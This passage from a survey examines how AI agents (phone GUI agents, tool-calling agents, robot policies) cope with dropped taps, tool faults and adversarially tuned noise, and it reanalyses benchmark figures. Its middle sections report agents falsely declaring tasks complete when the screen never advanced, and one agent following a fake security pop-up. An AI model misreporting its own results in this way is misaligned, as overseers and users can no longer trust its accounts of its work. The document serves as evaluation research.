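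Which model made the earlier mistakes may also matter. Four of the five agents kept the smallest share of their clean success on states left by GLM-5.3, which supplied the fewest states (36). A stronger predecessor might leave fewer but subtler errors. This is only a possibility, because the sample is small and the tasks differed for each predecessor.

None of the three benchmarks starts the tested agent from states produced by its own slips, and success rates can differ greatly depending on how the starting states are produced. π0 solved 52.5% of episodes after Zhang and colleagues' short burst of random movement, but only 6.6% when another team changed the arm's pose. The two teams may have used different versions of π0, but five random commands probably also leave the hand closer to its usual path than joint offsets of up to 0.5 radians do. To predict how well an agent recovers from its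 own slips, an evaluator would need to collect states from its noisy episodes and test each as often as it occurs there.

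## Phone agents whose taps are delayed or dropped

A phone agent looks at a screenshot, decides where to tap, swipe or type, and sends the command to the phone. If the phone drops a tap, the next screenshot shows an unchanged screen. The agent can try again, much like the corridor agent on the grid, if it notices that nothing happened and has steps left.

### A layer between the agent and the phone

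Liu and colleagues built AndroidReality on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on an emulated phone, such as saving a contact or recording an audio clip. They added software between the agent and the emulator that every command and screenshot passes through. This software can introduce execution noise by dropping or delaying a tap, freezing the app or sending the phone back to the home screen. It can also interrupt the task with an advertisement, a permission request or a message notification, or alter the display with larger text, dark colours or a rotated screen.

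The 24 types of disturbance are six action faults, ten interruptions and eight display changes. Each task has one fixed disturbance, the same for all eight agents, which makes the comparison between them fair. However, each agent attempts each disturbed task only once. Judging from the percentages, 28 tasks have an action fault, 44 have an interruption and 44 have a display change, so each type of action fault appears in fewer than five tasks on average.

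In the dropped-tap condition, each action has an 8% chance of disappearing, so an episode of ten actions has a 57% chance of losing at least one. In the delay condition, 15% of actions arrive 1.5 seconds late. The step limit is 20 times the number of steps a person needs, in both clean and disturbed episodes.

### Scores with and without disturbances

These are the overall success rates of the six agents from the GUI-Owl family:

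| Agent | Clean | Disturbed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.79% | 48.28% | 15.51 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.66% | 41.81% | 22.85 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.71% | 26.29% | 22.42 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.10% | 29.74% | 13.36 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.90% | 37.07% | 19.83 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.67% | 43.10% | 24.57 |

GUI-Owl-32B and the much smaller GUI-Owl-7B were almost level on the clean test, but the smaller model led by 6.5 points under disturbance.

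Liu and colleagues report that the eight agents' scores dropped by 13 to 36 points. The 36-point drop, for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is probably wrong. They took that model's clean score, 64.2%, from its developers' paper instead of measuring it. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured only 29.7% for the same model on 236 tasks based on AndroidWorld, even though they counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

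UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved about 28% of the disturbed tasks in AndroidReality. If its clean score in that setup was near 30%, the disturbances lowered its success rate very little. The other UI-TARS agent's clean score, 33%, also comes from another source, and its drop of about 7 points is below the stated range. The drops of 13 to 25 points for the six GUI-Owl agents are more reliable.

### Displays, pop-ups and lost taps

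Liu and colleagues report that most agents lost the most points to display changes and the fewest to action faults. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B was an exception, losing 13.64 points to display changes, 19.64 to action faults and 26.13 to interruptions. The three groups also contain different tasks, and one task is worth 3.6 points in the action group, so the order is a rough tendency at best.

Types of disturbance within the same group also differed widely in their effects. Among the types that hurt all six GUI-Owl agents, message notifications cut average success from 73% to 13%, though apparently on only five tasks. A more compact display cut it from 59% to 13%, and a temporarily frozen screen cut it from 69% to 47%.

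The agents varied most in how they handled interruptions. Some closed a pop-up at once, while others treated it as part of the task. In one episode, a fake security warning appeared while GUI-Owl-7B was supposed to be deleting three recipes. The agent pressed "Continue" and worked through several pages of a fake security review until it ran out of steps. In another, it dismissed a message while adjusting the screen brightness, ended up on the home screen and declared the task complete.

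GUI-Owl-1.5-4B lost only 2.27 points to interruptions, while GUI-Owl-1.5-2B lost 29.54. The low clean success rate that Liu and colleagues warn about explains only part of the difference. The 4B model solved 14 of the 44 tasks in this group under clean conditions, so it could have lost almost 32 points, but it still solved 13 with interruptions. It went from two successes to none on the five notification tasks, so it must have gained at least one success on the others. With one run per task, such gains may be luck.

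### Why a lost tap often costs little

According to Liu and colleagues, action faults have little effect because the agents usually tap the same place again when a tap doesn't change the screen. Each tap has an 8% chance of being lost, so two in a row are lost only about once in 156 tries, and the generous step limit leaves room for the extra tap. The agents' robustness is partly accidental, since they can succeed this way without working out what went wrong.

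Liu and colleagues drew this explanation from reading the agents' traces. They did not test it by preventing an agent from repeating its taps, but results from other benchmarks fit it. Gan and colleagues altered some of the agents' actions before execution, for example by moving a tap to the wrong place or turning it into a long press. GUI-Owl-7B solved 63.1% of clean tasks, 59.3% with misplaced taps and 55.5% with the wrong kind of press. When the screen stopped responding for several steps, its success rate fell to 42.4%.

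Because Gan and colleagues allow three attempts, their scores can understate the damage. If an agent's chance of success falls from 70% to 55% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in three falls only from 97% to 91%.

Tests of web agents show more directly when repeating an action works. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. In one condition, each action failed with probability 0.35. In another, some buttons needed a double click, with no indication of this on the page.

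| | Clean | Random failures | Double click needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of checkpoints passed | 54% | 46% | 26% |
| Runs with identical actions in a row | 58.4% | 83.2% | 96.0% |

StressWeb's scores count intermediate checkpoints rather than finished tasks, so they aren't comparable with AndroidReality's. Scores within StressWeb can be compared fairly because the tasks are the same. One run repeated the same action 92 times. Repetition gets an agent past a random failure, but separate single clicks won't open something that needs a double click.

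People completed every task in both conditions. With random failures, they needed 10.3 steps on average instead of 7.0, close to the 10.8 that repeating each failed action would take. The models had far more trouble, even though they also repeated actions more often.

### When repeating the tap does harm

The same habit accounts for many of the failures with changed displays. After the screen rotates or the text size changes, an agent may tap where the button used to be. If nothing happens, it taps there again, sometimes dozens of times. An unchanged screen can mean that the phone dropped the tap or that the agent missed the button, and repeating the tap helps only if it was dropped.

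Real phones also lose taps in ways that aren't random. *Coati* (2026), which describes an agent installed as an Android app, reports that some lists ignore taps generated by software, so the agent tries a different kind of click when tapping a list item changes nothing. One app dropped presses of 50 milliseconds or longer just after it opened, so the developers shortened the agent's taps to 20 milliseconds. In both cases, repeating the original tap could fail every time. AndroidReality's random drops don't include such persistent faults, so they may make repetition look more useful than it is.

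A late tap can lead an agent to repeat an action by mistake, because the screen at first looks the same as if the tap had been lost. Suppose an agent taps a menu button and sees no change. If it taps again, the menu opens, or at worst opens and closes, which wastes a step or two. Now suppose it taps "Send £50" in a payment app that doesn't guard against duplicates, and again sees no change. A second tap sends the money if the first was lost, but sends another £50 if the first was only late.

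Suppose also that the phone drops 8% of taps and delays another 15% until after the agent next checks the screen. These are AndroidReality's rates, although its episodes never combine the two faults. If the screen hadn't changed, the tap would be delayed rather than dropped in 15 of 23 cases, so repeating the payment would send the money twice about 65% of the time. The agent could avoid this by checking the account history before trying again.

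Extra taps also spoil ordinary tasks. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), 4.9% of the classified failures of agents that work through the phone's screen involved tapping back-to-back without checking the screen in between. In a recording task, for example, the first tap starts the recording and the second immediately stops it.

*AndroidFlux* (2026) uses a language model to find errors in phone agents' runs, and its instructions to that model make a similar distinction. Under these instructions, a harmless missed tap is acceptable if the agent can retry it. But after a correctly aimed tap on "save", "delete" or "confirm", a slow screen update is not enough evidence that the action failed.

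Some agents fail in the opposite way, by not repeating an action that had no effect. Liu and colleagues found runs in which the phone dropped a tap and the agent carried on as if the tap had worked. The agent often ended these runs by reporting success, even though the screen had never advanced.

### When the screen does not wait

An agent can still save a contact after another second and a half of delay, but some actions are possible only for a short time. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) built five small tasks in which the screen keeps changing while the agent thinks. In one comparison, an agent received the same screenshots at the same times in two conditions. It succeeded in 96% of trials when the opportunity to act stayed open, and in 29% when the opportunity could pass before the agent's action arrived.

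In another task, the agent had to click a moving balloon. At the higher speeds, it always missed when it aimed at the balloon's original position. When the software moved the click to the balloon's latest observed position just before sending it, success rose from 0% to 100%, although the model took just as long to respond. The agent had chosen the right action, but its coordinates were out of date. Repeating the old click would miss again, and if a notification has vanished, there is nothing left to click.

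### A check before each action

Liu and colleagues also tested a recovery method that needs no training. Before each action, the model that drives the agent uses the current screenshot and recent actions to check whether the agent is stuck repeating itself, whether the last action had its intended effect, whether a pop-up is in the way, and whether the screen still belongs to the task. If the model detects a problem, the agent gets a few steps to fix it, for example by closing the pop-up or trying another button, and then returns to the task.

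Liu and colleagues tried this with GUI-Owl-7B on all 116 tasks. Failures fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. (The clean score in the table above implies 42 failures, not 44, so the clean baseline is uncertain by a task or two.) The researchers conclude that the disturbances exposed weaknesses that also cause failures in clean episodes.

The method improved GUI-Owl-7B both with and without disturbances, but barely changed the gap between the two. The agent failed 16 more tasks with disturbances than without them before the method was applied, and 15 more afterward. An evaluator who looked only at this gap, the robustness drop, would miss almost all of the benefit.

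The check alone wouldn't solve the payment problem. If no confirmation is visible, the model may treat the payment as failed and try another way to send it. It can also answer "uncertain", which is safer for a payment until the agent has looked at the account history.

### Successful runs with mistakes along the way

Agents also make mistakes without any disturbance. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced GraceBench in *How GUI Agents Fail* to examine how agents reach their results on physical phones. They mapped the screens of ten apps and the actions that lead from one to another, then marked the valid routes for each of 169 tasks. They recorded eleven models attempting every task, with both brief and detailed instructions and a limit of 15 actions.

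AI models labelled each step as progress, no change, a departure from the valid routes or a return to them. Human experts checked about a tenth of the eligible steps. Their agreement with the labels was 0.77 to 0.87, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In 663 of the 1,294 successful runs, the agent left a valid route or wasted actions in a loop. In 126 of those, it looped without ever leaving a valid route. A success rate counts all 663 the same as runs that go straight to the goal.

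GraceBench also scores recovery. Each departure scores 1 if the agent returns in one step, ½ if it takes two, and so on, and 0 if it never returns. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9% with both kinds of instruction, but the lowest average recovery score, about 0.45. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct scored about 0.65 for recovery but completed 17% to 24% of the tasks.

This doesn't show that GUI-Owl is better at recovering from the same mistake. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol left the valid routes on 12% of its steps and GUI-Owl on 33%. The stronger model's few mistakes may be hard to undo, while the weaker model also makes many that are easy to undo.

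Among comparable runs, agents that returned within three decisions completed the task 25.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% for those that did not. The quick returns may have followed mistakes that were easier to recover from, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of recovery alone.

Finishing a task after making a mistake can be a sign of fragility or of robustness. Suppose an agent opens the wrong menu, goes back and finishes the task. Its mistake was unforced and used two of its 15 actions, which it might have needed if the phone had also dropped some taps. But it also recovered from the wrong menu, which an agent that went straight to the goal never had to do. To find out which matters more, an evaluator could start both agents from the wrong menu many times, with the same number of actions left, and compare how often they finish.

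## Tool-using agents whose calls fail

Many language-model agents act by calling software tools. To cancel an order, for example, the agent writes the name of a cancellation tool and the order number, and a program runs the request and sends back a written reply. A failed call often produces an error message, which makes the fault easier to notice than a failed tap on a phone, where the agent has to work out from the screen whether the tap worked. But the message doesn't always show whether the action took effect.

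### Loud and silent faults

A *loud* fault produces an error message. A *silent* fault produces a reply that looks normal but is out of date, incomplete or wrong.

| Fault | Did the tool do what the agent asked? | What the agent receives | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief failure | No | An error | Try again |
| Rate limit (too many requests) | No | An error, often with a waiting time | Wait, then try again |
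| Outage | No | The same error every time | Find another way or report the problem |
| Stale read | Yes | An old version of the record | Read it again later |
| Truncated reply | Yes | Part of the data | Request the rest |
| Time-out after a completed write | Yes | An error | Check before trying again |

The faults in the first three rows are execution noise in the strict sense, because the action never happens. Stale and truncated replies are observation noise. Studies of tool faults usually include both kinds without separating them in their overall scores.

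The last fault returns an error message, but the message can mislead. Suppose 5% of writes (calls that change data) fail before they reach the database, and another 1% take effect but report a time-out. If both produce the same message, one in six of these errors comes from a write that succeeded. As with the phone agent's delayed payment, a retry can then make the change twice. Some services prevent this by letting the caller attach a unique code to each request and ignoring any second request with the same code. Whether a retry is safe therefore depends on the tool as well as the agent.

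### A fault model with five types

*Luck Is Not Skill* uses a simulated back office where an agent handles customers' requests, such as changing an address or refunding part of an order. The agent has 13 tools: five read data, six change it, one waits and one ends the task. A program then compares every field of the final database with the expected result.

Each eligible call has a probability p of a fault. When a fault occurs, the simulator picks its type using these weights:

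- brief failure, 0.45
- rate limit, 0.15
- outage, 0.10
- stale read, 0.15
- truncated reply, 0.15

If a fault type can't affect a particular tool, the simulator rescales the weights of the other types. A tool that changes data can't return a stale record or a shortened list, so about 64% of its faults are brief failures, 21% are rate limits and 14% are outages.

The types also differ in how long they last. After a brief failure, a retry has a fresh chance of working. A rate limit blocks every call until the agent has waited long enough. An outage blocks the same request for the rest of the episode. At p = 0.25, a write has about a 3.6% chance of hitting an outage on its first attempt, so a task with three writes has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one. Unless another tool can make the same change, even a perfect agent fails those episodes, so the best possible score is below 100%,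 as it was on the slippery ice.

The simulator ties each random draw to the tool, the record and the number of times the agent has made that request, so two agents that each try to refund the same order for the first time get the same draw. A fault fixed to "the third call" could hit different actions for two agents that make the same calls in a different order.

The faults an agent happens to meet have a large effect on its results. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, they accounted for 33% to 38% of the variation in an agent's success on the same task before training, and 44% to 53% after training with faults.

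### From faults per call to faults per episode

If m calls each have an independent probability p of a fault, the probability of at least one fault in the episode is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

| Fault rate per call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 87.8% |
| 25% | 76.3% | 94.4% | 99.7% |

In the back office, a scripted agent needed an average of 6.6 calls to solve a task when there were no faults. For 6.6 calls at p = 0.25, the formula gives an 85% chance of at least one fault, but only about three quarters of the trained agents' episodes contained one. One reason may be that some calls, such as the one that ends the task, are not eligible for faults.

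Using the average length also overestimates the share of episodes with a fault. If half the episodes have 3 calls and half have 10, the average is 6.5 calls. The formula then gives 85%, but the true share is 76%, because the long episodes would almost certainly contain a fault even with fewer calls, so their extra calls add little. Counting the episodes with faults directly is safer.

Retries complicate the formula further because the added calls can also fail. Rate limits and outages make faults cluster, so the calls are not fully independent.

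### Agents that do not retry

*Luck Is Not Skill* trained copies of Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, in this back office. Some copies trained without faults and others with faults at p = 0.25. These are their average success rates, from two training runs without faults and three with faults:

| Test | Trained without faults | Trained with faults |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Faults on 10% of calls | 80.3% | 82.1% |
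| Faults on 25% of calls | 56.4% | 66.8% |
| Two unfamiliar fault types, on 25% of calls | 77.0% | 79.5% |
| First attempt at every write fails | 56.8% | 72.2% |

Each run covers 200 tasks, with four draws of the faults per task except in the last row, which has one. (The fault-trained figures are for the better of two training methods.)

Training with faults lowered scores on the clean test by about 2 points but raised them by about 10 when 25% of calls failed. When 10% of calls failed, the gain was under 2 points, so testing only at that rate would have missed most of the benefit.

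In the last row, the only faults are failed writes. The agent just has to repeat each one, and the limit on calls allows for this. The agents trained without faults still lost 33 points, probably because they often don't try again, or try again with a different request.

The unfamiliar faults are a completed write that reports a time-out and a read with one field missing. They lower the same agents' scores by only 13 points, but this doesn't show that the agents can recognise a completed write. The success check covers only the database, which is already in the correct state when the time-out is reported. An agent can therefore pass by giving up at that point, even though giving up fails the previous test.

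The results also make it possible to check a tempting shortcut. Suppose each fault ruins an episode with a fixed probability d, however common faults are. With a fault rate of ε per call, success would be

p(ε) = p(0) × (1 − dε)ᵐ.

For the agents trained without faults, the result at a 10% failure rate implies that d is about 0.22 if an episode has five calls. With that value, the formula predicts 67% success when 25% of calls fail, but the agents' actual success rate was 56.4%. Assuming ten calls gives almost the same prediction. The same calculation overestimates success for all 14 models trained in the study.

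The likely reason is that recovery gets harder as faults become more common, because retries also fail more often and each one uses part of the call limit. An agent's recovery rate at one noise level therefore poorly predicts its success at another.

### Faults that the test software repairs

Rabanser and colleagues tested much stronger models. The version of their study presented at the ICML 2026 conference covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026. The researchers tested them on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

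Their software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. Nine in ten of these faults were explicit errors: time-outs, server errors, rate limits and network failures. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies. They measure fault robustness by the retention ratio, capped at 1.

Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and slightly lower on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most models recover reliably from technical failures. They found larger differences between models when they reworded the instructions.

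The scores may be high only because the test was mild. In the published code, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives any result. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the chance that all three fail is 10.5% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The agent would then receive a fault on only 2.1% of its calls. In a ten-call episode, it would have a 19% chance of receiving at least one, compared with 89% if every fault reached it.

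Elsewhere in the paper, Rabanser and colleagues write that the agent itself may retry, so the experiments may not have worked exactly like the published code. If the experiments did match the code, the scores reflect the software's retries more than the agents' behavior. The researchers also acknowledge that their disturbances cover only some of the conditions agents face in use.

Capping the ratio at 100% hides how much of the result is chance. Suppose faults have no effect on an agent, but its results vary between runs, and it solves 15 of the 26 airline tasks in one run and 17 in another. If the faults were in the 17-task run, the ratio is 113%, which the cap reduces to 100%. If they were in the 15-task run, the ratio is 88%. The two capped scores average 94%, which looks like a small loss even though the faults had no effect. From the uncapped figures, a reader could also see that a difference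 of two tasks can occur by luck.

### Repeated runs, rewording and faults together

*ReliabilityBench* measures R(k, ε, λ), the probability that an agent solves a task in all k of its attempts when the instructions are reworded with strength ε and the tool faults have strength λ. The paper calls the plot of R against these settings a reliability surface. Requiring repeated success is a strict test. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has an 81% chance of passing two attempts in a row and a 43% chance of passing eight.

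The experiments used 20 tasks, two attempts per setting, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. At the higher fault level, 17.5% of calls had a fault. Half of these faults were time-outs or rate limits, and half were partial replies, stale data or changes in the data's format. The paper tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with 480 episodes each. Each model ran in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which also reflects on its failures.

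Faults lowered ReAct's success by 7.5% and Reflexion's by 10.0%. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and Reflexion from 35 of 52. The paper suggests that self-reflection may worsen the effects of faults, but these counts are too small to establish that. The recovery rates differ by 14 points (95% confidence interval about −3 to 31), and the true uncertainty is probably greater because many of the faults come from the same few tasks.

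Another 320 episodes compared types of fault, with 80 episodes for each:

| Faults | Episodes solved |
|---|---|
| Time-outs only | 79 of 80 |
| Partial replies only | 78 of 80 |
| Mixed | 77 of 80 |
| Rate limits only | 75 of 80 |

The paper identifies rate limits as the most harmful type of fault, but the results for rate limits and time-outs differ by only four episodes. According to the paper's pseudocode, both faults return an error message, and the agent can retry immediately with a fresh chance of success. The two faults may therefore differ only in the wording of the message. If the gap is real, agents may give up more readily when they read that they have reached a limit. The paper describes agents abandoning tasks after such errors.

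The reported surface falls from 96.88% with no disturbance to 84.0% with both rewording and faults. These figures can't be the shares of tasks that Gemini solved in both attempts, because 20 tasks and two agent designs give 40 pairs of attempts per setting, so every share would be a multiple of 2.5%. The first figure matches 155 of 160, the share of single episodes solved with unchanged instructions across both fault levels, so it probably includes episodes with faults. The surface is a useful way to organise a test, but these measurements of it are unreliable.

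### Faults chosen to do damage

The studies discussed so far choose their faults at random. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to write disturbances that would lower scores as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. They tuned that model's instructions against a strong reference agent (they give OpenAI's o3 as an example), then used the same instructions for every model they tested.

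The tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete replies, false information, misleading content and irrelevant text. The results are therefore closer to performance under attack than to an average over random faults at a known rate.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench and VitaBench, two sets of multi-step customer requests, and on 500 questions that require searching for information. Each model attempted each task four times. These are some of the τ²-bench results, all with the models' reasoning mode on:

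| Model | Clean | Tool noise | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 75% |
| GLM-4.6 | 75% | 56% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 57% | 78% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 31% | 53% |

Qwen3-Max led GPT-5.2 by 6 points without noise but trailed it by 5 with noise. It also lost its 17-point lead over o3. Across all 25 combinations of model and reasoning mode, noise lowered average success on τ²-bench from 64% to 42%.

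o3 had the highest retention ratio of all 25 agents, so the disturbances hurt it least. If o3 was the reference agent they were designed to hurt, the tuning doesn't seem to have found weaknesses specific to it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They report that reasoning models did relatively worse in most scenarios, often because they treated the noise as meaningful and reasoned from it. But in their τ²-bench results for tool noise, models with reasoning on kept 69% of their clean success on average, compared with 62% for the others. Six of the eight models tested in both modes kept a larger share with reasoning on, though several of the differences were small.

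In AgentNoiseBench, failed calls lowered the average score more than any other type of noise, to 0.31. Incomplete and irrelevant replies lowered it less. This seems to conflict with the high scores that Rabanser and colleagues found under faults that mostly produced error messages. But the failed calls in AgentNoiseBench include calls to tools that are unavailable or not set up, which a retry may never fix. How long a fault lasts may matter more than whether it produces an error message.

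Wang and colleagues also found that, in the four model families they compared, noise in the middle of an episode did more damage than noise near the beginning or end.

### False replies that look normal

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, examined the moment when a bad reply arrives. They used 53 retail tasks from τ²-bench and one small model, Qwen3-8B. For each task, they replayed the correct first steps and then changed the reply to a single order lookup in one of three ways:

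- They replaced the order details with an error message.
- They changed the order's status to a different valid one.
- They replaced the payment method's ID with a valid-looking one that did not belong to the customer.

Not every task suited the last two changes, so these have fewer cases. The tool's database stayed correct throughout.

They first measured how unexpected each reply was, using the probability the model assigned to its text. When the model was given only a description of the tool, the error message was more unexpected than the true reply in all 53 tasks. The two false replies were not consistently more unexpected than the true one, because both had the correct format.

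They then also gave the model the earlier conversation and measured how much this changed the result. The wrong payment ID now stood out in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct ID had already appeared, and in none of the six where it had not. The wrong status showed no clear pattern. To detect it, the model would often have had to reason from the customer's description or the shop's rules, since there was no earlier value to compare it with.

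The team also calculated the probability of each possible next action, which could be a call to one of 16 tools or a message to the customer. In 31 of the 53 tasks, the model was almost certain of its next action even with the true reply. In the remaining tasks, its most likely action changed this often:

| Change to the reply | Most likely action changed |
|---|---|
| Error message | 15 of 22 |
| Wrong order status | 6 of 20 |
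| Wrong payment ID | 0 of 16 |

After an error, the agent still lacks the order details, so changing its plan is usually sensible. The wrong payment ID usually stood out from the conversation in the model's probabilities, but the model carried on as before. The wrong status was harder to detect, yet it sometimes changed the model's choice. How much a false reply stands out is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it will affect the model's next action.

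Xu, Pedersen and colleagues also found that some subtle false replies made the model more likely to change data instead of reading it again. For example, if a lookup wrongly shows a shipped order as pending, the agent may try to cancel it. In this experiment, one more lookup would have returned the true status.

The study did not run the tasks to the end, so it doesn't show how many of these choices would have caused a failure. For example, a tool might refuse to cancel a shipped order, which would turn the silent fault into an explicit error.

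## How to choose a perturbation model

A *perturbation model* specifies what a disturbance changes, how often it occurs, how strong it is, and whether one fault makes another more likely. An evaluator also has to decide what the agent knows about the disturbance, whether the agent trains on it, and how long the agent has to finish the task. Any of these choices can change a score by ten points or more, or change which agent ranks first.

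| Choice | Case | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the disturbance enters | OpenVLA-OFT with position errors of 2 cm | 96.0% if only the model gets the false position | 47.0% if the arm's controller gets it |
| Strength | Best model on LIBERO's Object tasks | π0.5 at level 3 (93.0%) | Cosmos Policy at level 4 (75.4%) |
| Timing | Corridor agent, with a 10% chance of a slip on each turn | 95.7% if slips are independent | 65.6% if they come in blocks of five |
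| What the agent is told | Jev on slippery ice, share of optimal moves | 37.0% if told that moves can slip | 62.4% if told where each move could land |
| Training | Small tool-using agents, with faults on 25% of calls | 56.4% if trained without faults | 66.8% if trained with them |
| Time allowed | OpenVLA-OFT at 100 commands per second, share of clean success kept | 70.7% with the usual number of seconds | 3.4% with the usual number of commands |

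The robot results come from Cui and colleagues, the tool results come from *Luck Is Not Skill*, and the results on ice come from Deußer and colleagues. The corridor is the one on the slippery grid.

Cosmos Policy leads only narrowly at level 4, where π0.5 scored 74.0%. It also solved none of the Object episodes at that level when the arm ran at a quarter of its normal rate, which the average doesn't show. At level 5, π0.5 and OFT-Plus are practically tied for first at about 68%.

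The last row compares a time limit set in seconds with one set in commands. LIBERO's Spatial tasks normally allow 220 commands, or 11 seconds. At 100 commands per second, 220 commands last only 2.2 seconds, so the arm has little chance to finish. π0.5 kept 92.9% of its clean success when the limit stayed at 11 seconds and 3.6% when it stayed at 220 commands.

### Independent faults and bursts

No benchmark discussed so far compares bursts of faults with independent faults at the same average rate, but the grid shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose the turns fall into blocks of five, and each block has a 10% chance that every move slips and a 90% chance that none does. Each turn still has a 10% chance of a slip.

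| Agent | Independent slips | Slips in blocks of five |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 58.2% | 81.5% |
| Corridor | 95.7% | 65.6% |
| Replay | 18.5% | 65.6% |

The corridor agent can lose four of its 20 turns and still succeed, but a single bad block takes away five. It therefore succeeds only if all four blocks are good, which has probability 0.9⁴. The replay agent also needs four good blocks, so observing the world no longer gives the corridor agent an advantage over it. Bursts help the replay agent because they concentrate the slips in fewer episodes. The lane agent needs only two good blocks to cover its ten squares, and it moves from second place to first.

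Rate limits and outages make real tool faults cluster, so an average fault rate is not enough to specify a test.

### Training on the disturbance

Agents usually cope better with a disturbance they have trained on, and training without it can even do harm. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet tasks, with and without a store of skills it had learned in clean conditions. Without the store, adding noise to the test hardly changed the results. With the store, one type of noise made 11 results worse and one better, and noise in the evidence made 10 worse and one better. The paper attributes this to assumptions in the skills about how the task material looks, which noise makes false. This noise affects what the agent reads, not its actions, but a memorised sequence of moves fails under execution noise for much the same reason.

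Training on one disturbance can also lower performance elsewhere. In a pilot study, Cui and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations with randomly moved cameras. The retrained model did better with moved cameras on two of the four suites, but no better with faults in the arm's movement, and its clean success on the Long tasks fell to 69%. It kept an average of 76% of its clean success across all the disturbances, down from 79% before retraining. A second version, trained more on Long tasks, recovered some of the clean success but lost most of the gains with moved cameras.

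### Random and worst-case noise

The slips on the grid are random. Tessler and colleagues instead define two ways for an adversary to interfere, each with a strength α between 0 and 1. In the first, the agent's action takes effect with probability 1 − α, and the adversary picks the action with probability α. In the second, the adversary interferes at every step, and the executed action is a fixed mixture,

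(1 − α)a + αā,

where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's.

Tessler and colleagues compare the first model to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot. The second makes sense only for actions that have a meaningful average, such as motor commands, and not for choices such as tapping "Save" or "Delete".

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give an equation for evaluating a policy under the first model. Applied to success rates, for a policy without randomness, it is

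V(s) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α min Q(s, b), taken over all actions b.

Here V(s) is the probability of success from state s, a is the action the agent chooses in s, and Q(s, b) is the probability of success if action b takes effect in s and the episode then continues under the same rule.

On the lane, the adversary's best action is always to push the agent over the drop, which makes success impossible. When α is 0.1, the lane agent therefore has a 90% chance of getting past each square and a 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, chance of getting past all ten. With random slips at the same rate, it succeeds 58.2% of the time, because half of the slips only push it into the wall. In the corridor, the adversary can at most waste a turn, so the corridor agent scores 95.7% with either the adversary or random slips.

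The random figure is the success rate to expect over many episodes if slips go left and right equally often. The adversarial figure is useful when the evaluator knows how often actions go wrong but not what replaces them. It is the lowest success rate that any choice of replacement actions could produce, as long as the chance of a slip on each turn is at most 10%, whatever happened before.

Bursts break that condition because the next move is certain to slip within a bad block. The corridor agent succeeds 65.6% of the time under bursts, far below its 95.7% against the adversary. A worst-case score can therefore be too optimistic if the evaluator assumes the wrong timing for the slips.

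A policy that is ideal for random slips can be useless against an adversary. The agent that keeps pressing against the lane's wall moves forward only when it slips, so it always reaches the goal eventually if slips are random, but never does if an adversary can prevent them.

Tessler and colleagues' two models also differ in whether the agent may need to act randomly to do as well as possible. It never does under the first model, but sometimes does under the second. For example, suppose that under the second model a robot has to steer round a post, left and right are equally good, and the adversary's action has half the weight. If the robot always steers fully left, the adversary steers fully right and the robot hits the post, but if the robot picks a side at random each time, the adversary can cancel its choice only about half the time.

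Wang and colleagues tuned the noise in AgentNoiseBench against a single reference agent, so it lies between random and worst-case. The other agents' scores are not averages over natural faults. They are not lower limits either, because noise tuned to one of those agents might lower its score further.

### Wrong instructions and faulty execution

An agent can also issue the wrong action. Game theorists call this a *trembling hand*, where a player means to make one move but, with a small probability, makes another. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to planning software, such as a program that directs a robot to build an arch from blocks. The robot may instruct its arm to move a different block from the one it planned to move, or to put the block in the wrong place. The arm then carries out the wrong instruction exactly as given.

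A perturbation model can describe errors with a list of probabilities for each state and intended action. In one example, the agent issues the action it intended with probability 0.90 and two others with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. The risk of error can differ between actions, and doing nothing may carry no risk.

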